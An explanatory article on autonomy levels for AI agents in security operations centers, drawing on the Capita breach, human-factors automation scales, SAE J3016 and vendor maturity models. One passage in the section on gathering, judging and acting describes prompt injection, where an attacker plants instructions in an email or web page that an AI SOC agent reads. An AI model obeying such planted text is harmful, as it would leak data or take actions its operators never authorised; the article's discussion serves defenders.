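# Autonomy Levels for Security Operations Centers

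## What a security operations center does and what it can delegate

A security operations center (SOC) is the team, with its tools, that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Some organizations staff their own SOC, others pay an outside company to run one, and large organizations often combine the two. Software has always done part of the work. Products built on language models now do more of it, including investigations that used to need a trained analyst, so SOCs have to decide how much to let software do without a person. To help with this decision, security vendors, industry analysts, academics and practitioners have proposed autonomy levels. These are numbered grades of how independently a system may act, from software that does nothing or only advises to software that acts alone. The idea comes from older scales for driving automation and for dividing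 work between people and machines.

An autonomy level is meaningful only in relation to the work it grades, which in a security operations center (SOC) is mostly handling alerts.

### The path of an alert

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes events from incidents. An event is anything observable that happens on a computer or network, such as a login or a software update. An incident endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or breaks security law or policy. A security operations center's job is to find the few incidents among a very large number of events.

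The search begins with logs, the records that computers, firewalls and applications keep of what happens on them. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects the logs in one place, checks them against rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert when something looks wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate explains in *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) that real attacks raise no alert if the rules are not sensitive enough, while overly sensitive rules raise so many false alarms that analysts miss real ones or respond to them late. The agency considers the second problem more common. Alerts also come from endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, which run on each laptop or server, monitor what programs do there, and can immediately block some of it.

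*Penalty Notice* (2025), by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reconstructs the history of one alert at Capita, a company that administers pensions and other services for hundreds of organizations. On 22 March 2023 an employee downloaded a malicious file. Within ten minutes the EDR tool had detected the activity, sent an alert to the SIEM and opened a task for a SOC analyst. The alert had the second-highest of Capita's four priority levels and included the phrases "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation", which describe an intruder stealing passwords and gaining higher permissions.

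In triage, a SOC decides which alerts to investigate and in what order. Software usually assigns a provisional priority, as it did here, and an analyst works through the queue. There is no common standard for these priorities, so each organization sets its own according to the risk it will accept. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of alerts of this priority within an hour.

The SOC should have investigated the alert immediately. The alert pointed the analyst to a runbook, a written procedure for analyzing and containing this type of threat, which included finding out how far the attack had spread. But the SOC did not take a response action, a change made to stop or limit an attack, until 58 hours after the alert, when it issued a command to isolate the laptop. Host isolation cuts a computer off from the network while the security team keeps control of it. The intruder had needed just over four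 hours to take over an administrator account with privileges across the network.

Capita objected that its EDR tool had stopped the malicious process immediately, and that the SOC could not itself remove the laptop from the network and had raised a ticket for someone else to do it. The ICO replied that Capita had not mentioned the automatic stop in its earlier answers, and that the process had still run long enough to download two more intrusion tools.

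Recovery, the return of systems to normal use, also went wrong, though less obviously. On 28 March staff removed the file, a virus scan found nothing, and Capita reconnected the laptop to the network. The ICO could not establish whether anyone had looked for the intruder elsewhere. Over the next two days the intruder copied nearly a terabyte of data, including records on about 6.6 million people, and on 31 March launched ransomware that locked staff out.

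The last step is review. Nelson and colleagues note that NIST's earlier guide put it at the end of the cycle, but SOCs now need to apply lessons while an incident is still running. Capita had problems to review long before March. Its SOC was understaffed and had missed its response targets for at least six months, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025).

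### Playbooks and agents

Capita's software detected the threat and queued it for analysts, but a person had to isolate the machine. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software can automate such steps. It runs playbooks, which are prewritten sequences of steps, such as quarantining a machine, blocking traffic and revoking a password, that start when a given type of alert arrives. A playbook that isolated any laptop showing signs of password theft could have acted within minutes on 22 March.

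It could also have isolated many healthy laptops. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform can mistake ordinary behavior for an incident and disrupt services people depend on, and it advises organizations not to adopt one until they have an experienced security team and a working SIEM. Playbooks are also rigid. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* that predefined rules often fail against new attack patterns.

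An AI SOC agent is software built on a language model that investigates alerts and may propose or take response actions. According to Mohsin and colleagues, such models add the ability to read unstructured text, analyze logs, summarize incidents and answer analysts' questions in ordinary language. A person chooses a playbook's steps in advance and can review them before anything runs, whereas an agent's model chooses each query after the alert arrives. The agent can therefore pursue unfamiliar leads, but nobody can inspect its exact path beforehand. A SOC controls an agent mainly by limiting what it can access and by reading the record of what it did.

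### Gathering, judging, recommending, acting

For the Capita alert, "letting the AI handle it" could mean four very different things. Software can gather information about the laptop's recent activity, the employee's logins, and any other machine that has run the same file. It can judge whether the alert is an attack or a harmless oddity. It can recommend an action, such as isolating the laptop and resetting the employee's passwords. Or it can carry out the action.

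Gathering information looks the safest to delegate, since a wrong query changes nothing. But Zeltser, in a guide for security leaders on granting authority to AI agents, warns that broad access can expose sensitive data. He also warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, steering it toward data or actions unrelated to its task. If software only recommends an action, nothing changes until a person acts. The risk of letting software act on its own depends largely on whether someone can undo the result. An administrator can quickly reconnect an isolated laptop, but can restore a deleted mailbox only if somebody kept a copy.

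People tend to underrate judging because it seems to change nothing. An agent that closes an alert as harmless touches no machine and disables no account, but the closure takes the alert out of the queue, and usually nobody looks at it again. If an agent wrongly isolates a machine, an employee who cannot work calls the help desk within minutes, whereas a wrong closure goes unnoticed until the intruder does something noticeable. Zeltser gives a similar case, in which an agent sorting reports from outside security researchers closes a genuine one as a duplicate. He recommends that a person check a sample of the closed reports every week.

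Mistaken closures are hard to catch because so few low-severity alerts are real threats. *One Missed Threat Per Week* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports an analysis of 25 million alerts, apparently by a vendor, in which nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts rated low-severity or informational. For an average organization with 450,000 alerts a year, that comes to about 54 real threats. The figures deserve caution, but if they are right, a tool that closed every low-severity alert unread would be correct nearly every time and still miss about one real threat a week. A high rate of correct closures is therefore weak evidence that software can safely close alerts.

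### Authority, autonomy and accountability

Authority is what a person or system is permitted to do. Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organization's incident response policy name the roles that may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. Senior leaders may keep some decisions, such as shutting down a critical service. A contract with an outside SOC provider should specify whether the provider may switch off a customer's service on its own initiative. Similarly, an AI agent may have permission to isolate laptops but not to touch servers.

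Autonomy is how independently a system may use the authority it has. Two SOCs can give the same agent permission to isolate laptops, but one may require an analyst to approve each isolation while the other lets the agent act without approval. The agent has the same authority in both SOCs but more autonomy in the second.

Accountability means having to answer for an outcome, whoever or whatever acted. In the Capita case, the ICO fined two companies in the group a combined £14 million. Capita had argued that its one-hour target was a private matter, not a regulatory or contractual duty, and that the regulator should not comment on it. The ICO disagreed and treated the target as evidence of what adequate security required. If a SOC writes down how fast its people or software will respond, a regulator may hold it to that.

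People most often describe autonomy by a human's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. A human is *in the loop* when a person approves each action. For example, an agent concludes that a laptop is stealing passwords and prepares a command to isolate it, which runs only if an analyst approves. A human is *on the loop* when a person watches and can intervene. In this case, the agent isolates the laptop immediately and posts the action to a screen, where the analyst on duty can reverse it. A human is *out of the loop* when no one takes part while the system acts. For example, an agent working overnight closes the phishing reports it considers harmless, and no one reads them before morning, if at all. A later audit may catch a mistake, but only after it has had its effect. The same agent can work under all three arrangements at once, because the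 terms describe how a SOC handles an action, not types of product.

### Why SOCs delegate

The case for delegating is based on the number of alerts, the speed of attacks and a shortage of people. Most of the supporting figures come from companies that sell security automation.

The most widely repeated recent figure for alert volume comes from a survey of 649 IT and security practitioners in North America, conducted by the research firm Ponemon Institute and commissioned by Crogl, a company that sells AI for security operations. According to CIO Dive, the survey found that enterprises receive an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigate 37% of them. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) adds that the average organization has seven people to manage those alerts. If those seven do all the investigating, each completes around 230 investigations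 a day, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) summarizes a survey by another vendor, Prophet Security, in which the average investigation takes 75 minutes, so the two surveys cannot be using the same definition of "investigate".

The surveys also differ on alert volume. In *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, Kohgadai (2026) reports that Prophet Security's respondents receive a median of roughly 100 alerts a day, with a few very large organizations pulling the mean up toward 1,000. The typical team probably receives far fewer than 4,330. Both surveys show a backlog, with Prophet Security's respondents leaving 28% of alerts uninvestigated and Ponemon's leaving 63%.

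An alert that nobody opens in that backlog gets no response, just like one that software wrongly closes, except that no person or machine has even assessed it. An imperfect agent may well be an improvement for the alerts a SOC already ignores. It is harder to decide whether to delegate the alerts that analysts do read today.

The usual measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the interval between arriving on one machine and moving to another. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint security, used its own casework to put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The ICO compared Capita's one-hour response target with those of 16 similar services and found a mean of just over an hour. At CrowdStrike's average, a SOC could meet such a target every time and still often respond after the intruder had moved to another machine.

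The evidence on staffing is weaker. The SANS Institute, a security training organization, surveyed 444 people who work in security operations for its sponsor-funded *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026). Lack of skilled staff was the challenge they named most often, but only 14% named it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*. The analyst firm Gartner (2026) expects AI in the SOC to improve triage and investigation but add to staffing pressure, because teams need new skills to run it.

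Delegation is well under way, and much of it is informal. The SANS Institute found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Where SOCs use these tools without one, an analyst may be relying on a tool's verdict without anyone having decided that the tool is reliable enough.

### What a level is for

An autonomy level is supposed to express the decision about what to delegate in a form that people can compare. A buyer looking at two products that both promise an "autonomous SOC" wants to know which one will isolate a machine without approval and therefore needs more dangerous permissions. A manager needs to know whether to have someone available overnight to approve the software's actions or to accept in advance the mistakes it will make without approval. An analyst starting a shift needs to know whether a colleague has looked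 at the alerts marked as closed.

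## The human-factors and driving scales behind SOC autonomy levels

The levels that vendors and analysts now propose for security operations centers draw on two older kinds of scale. Since the 1970s, human-factors researchers have used "levels of automation" to grade how work is divided between an operator and a computer. In 2014, automotive engineers published a scale for systems that steer and brake a car. Both use low numbers for manual work and high numbers for machines that work alone, so people easily mistake them for versions of the same scale.

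### Ten ways to divide a decision

Engineers once tended to think of a system as either automated or not. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better, such as improvising and exercising judgment, and what machines do better, such as responding quickly and applying force precisely. A designer who follows such a list assigns each job entirely to a person or to a machine.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, considered how a person and a computer could share control of a teleoperator, a machine with sensors and arms that a person controls from a distance. In this case it was an underwater vehicle that searches for and recovers objects. Murky water, time delays and clumsy arms made direct control difficult, but nobody could yet build a robot to do the work unaided. The practical answer was for a person to supervise a computer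 that took over parts of the task. T. L. Brooks was building such a system for his MIT thesis at about that time. His operator could record and save the movements that take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box, then replay them by pressing a button. The operator could take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing stop. A SOAR playbook works in much the same way.

To describe how much of a decision the computer might take over, Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels. Their table is three pages long, and later writers usually condense it to something like this:

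| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Works out the options, chooses one and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses one and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses one and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Recommends one option and carries it out on approval | Approves or refuses |
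| 6 | Chooses an action and carries it out after a set time | Can veto it before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to report | Learns of the action only if the computer reports it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts | Has no part |

Suppose the decision is whether to isolate a laptop. At levels 2 to 4 the software only advises, and at level 5 it waits for approval, so the laptop stays online if the analyst does nothing. At level 6 it goes offline unless the analyst intervenes. The analyst can still say yes or no, but moving a system from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the analyst is busy, asleep or looking at another screen.

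From level 7 upward the software acts without waiting for a person, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person is told. An agent that closes alerts as harmless and records the closures in a log that people open only when they have a reason is working at level 8. If it also selects which closures to report, it is working at level 9. A SOC can reach either level without anyone having chosen it, because people rarely think of closing an alert as an action. Roughly, a human is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at levels 6 and 7, and out of the loop from level 8.

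The idea spread beyond submarines. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard, defines automation as a device doing independently what a person used to do, and lists levels of automation from high to low. Sheridan and Verplank had set out to describe the possibilities, and later critics faulted their scale for giving no rule for choosing among them.

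### Four functions, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a way to choose. The ten levels mostly cover choosing and carrying out an action, but machines also do much of the work before that choice. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four functions. Information acquisition means sensing and collecting data, as a radar does when it scans the sky. Information analysis means working out what the data imply, as a cockpit display does when it projects an aircraft's path a few minutes ahead. Decision and action selection means choosing among possible responses, and action implementation means carrying out the choice. With a photocopier, for instance, the user may sort and staple the copies by hand or have the machine do both.

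The four ways of delegating the Capita alert (gathering, judging, recommending and acting) follow nearly the same division. Each function can be set anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the other three.

For Parasuraman and colleagues, the main test of a proposed level is its effect on the person who still has a part in the work. A designer should consider four effects:

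- mental workload;
- situation awareness, which is the operator's grasp of what is going on;
- complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that is usually right;
- the loss of skills that people no longer practice.

If a level does badly on these, the designer changes it and checks again. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do. This process gives a range of acceptable levels for each function rather than a single correct value. For air traffic control, for example, they recommend a high level for gathering and analyzing information, but for decisions only where the risk is low. They make an exception when the operator has too little time to respond, as when a combat aircraft is about to hit the ground.

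### One alert as four numbers

The model can describe how a SOC handles one kind of alert, such as a sign that someone has stolen a password from a laptop. Parasuraman and colleagues applied the ten numbered levels to decisions and gave the other functions only a range from low to high, so a profile with a number for each of the four functions extends the levels beyond decisions. The numbers here are illustrative and do not measure any product.

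During the day, an AI SOC agent collects the laptop's recent activity and the employee's logins without asking and lists every query in the case record, which is level 7 for acquisition. The agent then offers one explanation with its evidence, which the analyst accepts or rejects, so analysis is at level 4. It proposes isolating the laptop and goes ahead only if the analyst approves, which is level 5 for the decision. After approval, the software sends the command, checks that the laptop is offline and records the result, which is level 7 for implementation. The profile is 7-4-5-7.

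At night the SOC has one analyst, who is often busy. A manager who wants a faster response might raise only the third number, to level 6, so that the agent isolates the laptop after ten minutes unless the analyst objects. This would achieve little, because the agent still needs the analyst to accept its explanation before it can propose anything. The second number has to rise as well, perhaps to 7, which makes the profile 7-7-6-7. The ten-minute veto period also uses up about a third of the time available, because the average intruder in CrowdStrike's data moves to a second machine within 29 minutes. If the analyst is away from the desk, the wait delays the response without adding a human check.

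The day and night settings would also differ in their four effects on people. By day, a burst of alerts could leave the analyst approving isolations one after another, with little attention for each. The night setting removes that workload, but an analyst who seldom judges a case will know less about what is happening on the network, may stop checking the agent's explanations, and will be out of practice when the agent fails. The choice of level also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Isolating a payment server by mistake could stop a company's sales, which is far worse than cutting off one laptop, so the SOC might accept level 6 for laptops and keep servers at level 4 with the same agent.

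A profile also helps locate a delay. At Capita, both the decision and the isolation waited for people, so a tool that only improved the analysis would have produced findings that still had to wait.

The four numbers don't show who may change them. *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control* (Sheridan, 2011) separates the level of automation from allocation authority, the power to decide how a person and a machine divide the work. A manager who switches the agent from the day profile to the night profile at six o'clock holds that power, but if the agent switches itself between the same two profiles whenever the queue grows long, the software holds it.

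### The driving task and its fallback

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is better known as J3016. SAE International, an engineering association that develops technical standards for vehicles, prepared this edition with the International Organization for Standardization. SAE first issued J3016 in January 2014, after largely adopting a set of levels from Germany's federal highway research institute and adding a sixth for full automation.

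The levels rest on a definition of the task. Driving includes planning a trip, dealing with traffic on the way, and making the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane. SAE International leaves out the trip planning and calls the rest the dynamic driving task. It has six parts:

- steering;
- accelerating and braking;
- watching the surroundings for objects and events;
- responding to them;
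- planning maneuvers, such as a lane change;
- making the car noticeable with its lights, horn and signals.

A system counts as driving automation only if it performs some of this task continuously. Automatic emergency braking intervenes for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged, so a car with nothing more is at Level 0. A car with ordinary cruise control is also at Level 0, because cruise control holds a speed but does not respond to traffic.

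SAE International distinguishes monitoring from receptivity. Monitoring the driving environment means detecting, recognizing and classifying objects and events, and preparing to respond to them. Receptivity is the ability to notice a signal and turn one's attention to it. A person can notice a fire alarm, for example, without having monitored it. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, has to monitor both the road and the system, while a person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car only has to be receptive.

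An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a feature's maker designed it to work, such as types of road, weather, speeds, times of day and the presence of lane markings. J3016 gives the example of a vehicle for use only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A narrow domain can make a high level easy to reach. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. SAE International acknowledges that it has combined two independent questions, who does what and under which conditions, into a single set of numbers. An accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 must therefore include both its level and its domain.

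Fallback is the response when a failure prevents the system from driving reliably, or when the car leaves the system's operational design domain. A person who performs the fallback may keep driving. Otherwise the person or the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. For example, a driverless vehicle that develops a fault in a city center might turn on its hazard lights, pull over to the shoulder, park and call for help.

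A request to intervene is the alert a Level 3 system gives when it needs a person to perform the fallback. The system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert to give the person time to take over. If nobody does, some cars brake to a stop in their lane. SAE International treats this stop as a function of the vehicle, not of the driving automation, and it does not affect the automation level.

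### Levels 0 to 5

| J3016 level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches and responds | Who is the fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
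| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 0 the driver performs the whole driving task. At Level 1 a system either steers or controls the speed, as when a parking aid turns the wheel while the driver works the pedals. A Level 2 system does both, but it cannot recognize or respond to some events on the road. The driver therefore has to supervise it throughout and, by J3016's definition, is still driving.

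At Level 3 the system performs the entire driving task within its domain, and the person in the driver's seat may stop supervising it but remains the fallback. For example, a system that drives in freeway traffic jams may reach a crash it cannot handle and issue a request to intervene, and the person then has to steer around the wreck. Some Level 3 systems can stop safely by themselves when the road has a clear shoulder, but they are still Level 3 because a person has to be available when there is no shoulder.

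A Level 4 system performs the fallback itself, and the person becomes a passenger. A car that drives itself on freeways may alert the passenger to take over before the freeway ends, but if the passenger is asleep, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Level 5 removes the domain limits, so the system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person reasonably could. It may still stop and wait during a white-out snowstorm or a flood, as a person would.

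### What the J3016 levels do not claim

The J3016 levels do not rank safety or merit. SAE International describes J3016 as a classification that imposes no requirements. Suppose a maker believes its feature is at Level 4, but the feature occasionally relies on a remote person as its fallback. An observer can point out that the feature is therefore at Level 3, but cannot conclude from this that it is unsafe or non-compliant.

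The level numbers in J3016 are nominal and imply no order of quality, technical sophistication or deployment, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. J3016 is not entirely consistent on this point, since it also refers to Levels 3 to 5 as higher levels and describes a stepwise progression. Readers understandably see an ascending scale, because each step moves some duty from the person to the system or, at Level 5, removes the limits on where the system can work.

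The manufacturer assigns a level to express what it designed the feature to do. SAE International considers it impossible in practice to specify a set of tests that would conclusively establish a feature's level. If the person in a Level 3 car falls asleep, the feature remains at Level 3 and that person remains its fallback. A Level 5 feature does not drop to Level 4 because there is one road it cannot drive on. A prototype designed for Level 4 is at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises every trip. The level therefore describes the role the manufacturer expects users to play, but not how well the feature or its users perform.

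Finally, the level applies to a feature in use, not to the car. The same car may offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and valet parking at Level 4, and it is at Level 0 when the driver turns them all off. A feature can have only one level at a time, and SAE International does not allow fractions such as 2.5. It also advises against phrases such as "automated vehicle", because the automation applies to the driving rather than the vehicle.

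J3016 rejects the word "autonomous." Robotics researchers used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but popular use has extended it to almost any automation. Many vehicles called autonomous depend on communication with outside systems. In law, autonomy means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and its users' commands. A SOC framework that presents its "autonomy levels" as a counterpart to the driving scale therefore combines J3016's numbers with a word the standard's publisher avoids.

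### Deciding and taking over

*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) relates the ten human-factors levels to who has authority to make the final decision. J3016 levels depend on who performs a defined task and who takes over when the system cannot continue. The same machine can therefore rank high on one scale and low on the other. A Level 2 car makes hundreds of small steering corrections without asking anyone, which would put the steering at about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. J3016 rates the car Level 2 because the driver still has to watch the road and is the fallback.

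The two scales also diverge in a SOC. An agent that isolates laptops without approval and reports each case is at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, regardless of what happens when it fails. For example, its logs might stop arriving at three in the morning, or it might meet a type of machine that nobody configured it to handle. The ten levels don't cover such failures, but the agent's level on a scale like J3016 would depend on how they are handled. The arrangement resembles Level 3 if an analyst has to be on call to take over within minutes, and Level 4 if the agent can put its unfinished cases into a safe state without help. A manager deciding whether anyone has to be awake therefore needs the kind of information that J3016 provides, while the human-factors scale is useful to an analyst who wants to know whether the agent will ask before it isolates a colleague's laptop.

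## One scale for the whole SOC and the dispute over its top level

Parasuraman and colleagues graded four functions separately. Most scales that security companies publish give a whole SOC a single number, covering everything from collecting logs to isolating machines. One number is easier to remember and compare, but it leaves out detail. The companies and their critics agree that software will do more of a SOC's work, but they disagree about the top of the scale, where software needs little or no help from people.

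### The case for a single scale

Proponents want a common vocabulary. In *The Autonomous SOC Manifesto*, Faiz Shuja (2026) notes that dozens of companies advertise an "AI-powered SOC", a phrase that covers both simple alert grouping and software that responds to incidents by itself. Buyers cannot compare such products by their labels. Shuja is co-founder and chief executive of SIRP Labs, which makes one of them. He attributes J3016's success to clear definitions, not technical innovation, because they let regulators, insurers, manufacturers and researchers use the same scale. He expects a scale for SOCs to help researchers too. He cites a survey of 189 papers on AI in security operations, which found that most of the work concerns detection and triage, with little on how software should decide and respond when the evidence is uncertain.

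A scale can also serve as a roadmap. Stellar Cyber, another security vendor, warns in *Autonomous SOC* that moving from manual work to the most automated stage within a year would probably disrupt a team too much. A scale breaks the change into steps, and its designer can attach conditions to each one. Under Shuja's framework, a SOC that wants software to carry out low-risk actions alone needs confidence thresholds, written limits on what the software may do, a record of how it reached each decision, and continuous checks of its accuracy. Such safeguards are probably the best argument for a scale, because they remain useful even if no SOC ever reaches the top level.

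The third argument is that levels offer a way out of an all-or-nothing debate. In *Autonomous SOC Is a Journey, Not a Destination*, SentinelOne, which sells endpoint security software and an AI assistant for analysts, complains that the industry has split into believers and non-believers in the autonomous SOC. It argues that people who disagree about the final stage could still agree on where SOCs are today and what they should automate next. Debating whether a SOC can run without people does little to help a manager decide whether software may force an employee to log in again.

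### From cruise control to the autonomous SOC

Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece *The Road to Autonomous Security* is an early example of applying driving levels to security. It probably dates from before 2023, since it discusses the future of security automation without mentioning generative AI. The writer begins with cruise control, which spares drivers from holding down the accelerator but also makes them pay less attention, so they may enter a curve too fast. The writer sees a similar problem in tools that group alerts by IP address. Laptops change addresses as they move between networks, and several devices may use the same address over time, so the groups can mislead an analyst.

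The piece then adapts J3016's six levels by replacing the driver with an analyst. At Level 0 analysts do all the work, and at Level 1 they get some help from their tools. At Level 2 tools automate some response actions, but analysts have to stay engaged because the tools raise false alarms and miss real attacks. At Level 3 the tools can hunt for threats, investigate and respond, and analysts can take control at any time. At Level 4 all the tools can run by themselves under certain conditions, while analysts set the policies the tools enforce. At Level 5 the tools write the policies as well, although analysts can override them. The writer put most of the industry at Level 1 and thought SOAR was the strongest candidate for Level 2.

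By 2024 SentinelOne was presenting a more detailed version to customers. In *How AI is Driving the Autonomous SOC*, a talk he apparently gave that September as one of the company's security executives, Boehm went through the driving levels and then the same levels for the SOC. SentinelOne's *The Impact of AI in Accelerating Autonomous Security Operations* explains this scale in full and borrows J3016's terms as well as its numbers. The dynamic driving task becomes a dynamic security task, which covers all the operational and tactical work of an investigation, an incident response or another security job. The scale also keeps the operational design domain and the request to intervene, with an analyst in the driver's place.

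On this scale, a SOAR tool that enriches alerts and starts responses under an analyst's supervision is at Level 1. At Level 2, the software connects related alerts, suggests responses and handles some types of incident according to set criteria, but people oversee it and often make the final decision. At Level 3, it carries out whole investigations and responses under specific conditions, and requests human intervention when it meets something complex or new. A Level 4 system can also recover from its own malfunctions. SentinelOne expects the first such systems to work only in controlled environments with well-defined threats. Level 5 systems have no such limits, and SentinelOne's description includes predicting breaches and, less plausibly, using quantum computing.

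As in J3016, a system at a higher level relies less on a person to answer requests to intervene. Security companies' maturity scales give a manager much less help in deciding who has to be on call.

### Three scales compared

SentinelOne's Autonomous SOC Maturity Model has five levels and makes no comparison with driving. Shuja's SOC Autonomy Framework, published in April 2026, returns to J3016's six levels. *Introducing the AI Maturity Model for Cybersecurity* (Iddya, 2026) describes the five-level model of Darktrace, which sells AI-based threat detection.

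| Scale and level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne 0, manual operations | Raises alerts from single sources | Investigates and responds by hand |
| SentinelOne 1, rules-based operations | Combines sources by rule and runs playbooks, which can quarantine a machine | Designs and maintains the rules and playbooks |
| SentinelOne 2, AI-assisted operations | Tunes its own detection and answers questions in plain language | Investigates with the assistant's help |
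| SentinelOne 3, partial autonomy | Writes detection rules, suggests verdicts and takes lower-risk actions | Reviews the results and decides on containment |
| SentinelOne 4, high autonomy | Detects, investigates, responds and repairs | Guides and refines the AI |
| SIRP L0, manual SOC | Makes no decisions | Does everything |
| SIRP L1, assisted detection | Finds and prioritizes alerts | Investigates, decides and responds |
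| SIRP L2, automated triage | Sorts, enriches and connects alerts, and filters out false ones | Checks the results, investigates and responds |
| SIRP L3, conditional autonomy | Investigates, recommends and takes low-risk actions | Supervises and approves high-impact actions |
| SIRP L4, high autonomy | Handles most incidents from start to finish within set limits | Monitors, handles exceptions and updates policy |
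| SIRP L5, full autonomy | Handles every incident | Sets policy only |
| Darktrace L0, manual operations | Automates a few tasks at most | Triages, investigates, patches and reports by hand |
| Darktrace L1, automation rules | Follows fixed rules | Maintains and tunes the rules |
| Darktrace L2, AI assistance | Helps with research, summaries and triage | Checks for errors and decides |
| Darktrace L3, AI collaboration | Investigates fully, recommends actions and makes some decisions | Takes high-risk decisions and refines detection |
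| Darktrace L4, AI delegation | Performs most tasks and decisions by itself | Provides high-level oversight |

Stellar Cyber names five types of SOC instead of numbering levels of autonomy: manual, rule-based, AI-unified, AI-augmented human, and human-augmented AI.

These scales do not yet provide the common vocabulary that proponents want. *Agentic SOC explained*, by the threat detection vendor Vectra AI, counts at least six frameworks for SOC autonomy and concludes that none corresponds neatly to another. Analyst firms also lack a shared name for the products, which Gartner calls AI SOC agents and Omdia associates with the "agentic SOC".

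SentinelOne's two scales conflict. At Level 3 of its driving-based scale, software responds to the threats it can handle and passes novel ones to an analyst. At Level 3 of its maturity model, software analyzes a novel ransomware attack itself, but analysts decide on containment. A buyer who hears that a SOC is at Level 3 would have to ask which scale the speaker means.

### SentinelOne's five stages

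At Level 0 of the maturity model, a firewall raises an alert about suspicious traffic. An analyst then manually searches network logs and data from individual machines, reconstructs what happened, and blocks an address or isolates a machine. Hunting for threats that raised no alert takes deep expertise and a lot of time.

At Level 1, a rule can connect several failed logins with a sudden rise in outgoing traffic from the same address. The match starts a SOAR playbook, which checks whether the address belongs to a known threat and, if necessary, quarantines the machine. People have to keep revising the rules as attacks change.

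Level 2 adds machine learning and language models. SentinelOne gives two of its own products as examples. The first is a detection engine that it trained on over half a billion malware samples to judge whether a file is malicious. The second is Purple AI, an assistant that lets less experienced analysts investigate without learning a query language. An analyst can ask it in ordinary language whether there have been unusual login attempts, and it searches the data and returns prioritized results.

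At Level 3 the software predicts new attacks and writes the logic to detect them. It may take lower-risk actions, such as opening a ticket or making a user log in again. When it finds unfamiliar ransomware, it analyzes the malware's behavior, writes detection rules, suggests a verdict and opens a ticket for the owner of the affected machine. Analysts review this work, correct the rules where necessary, and decide whether to escalate or begin wider containment.

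Level 4 covers the whole process, with agents that restore infected machines, revoke stolen credentials and update firewall rules by themselves. SentinelOne treats this level as hypothetical. The company is unsure when or whether Level 4 will be possible, and thinks that may depend on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. It presents the article as thought leadership and warns that it does not describe features currently on sale. The model is therefore evidence of how SentinelOne wants customers to think about progress, but not that any product works at a given level.

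### SIRP's four dimensions

Shuja rates a system on his scale along four dimensions. Decision scope is the set of security decisions the AI makes without a person starting the process. The autonomous action rate is the share of incidents the AI resolves from start to finish without a person. Governance is the oversight a SOC has in place, from basic model tuning at L1 to comprehensive policies at L4 and L5. The human role ranges from making decisions, through supervising and monitoring, to setting policy.

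The lowest of the four dimensions determines a system's level. If its decisions reach L3 but its governance only reaches L1, the system is at L1. Shuja argues that governance limits how far the system can safely operate. The rule prevents a vendor from claiming a high level based on its software alone, and gives a SOC a reason to write policies and keep records before expanding what the software does.

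But the rule is also misleading when software already acts beyond its safeguards. Suppose an agent isolates laptops without approval and the SOC keeps almost no record of why. On Shuja's scale this system is at L1, the same level as software that only puts alerts in order. The level reflects how much autonomy the SOC has made safe, which may be much less than the software uses. A buyer or auditor would need to see all four dimensions to notice the difference.

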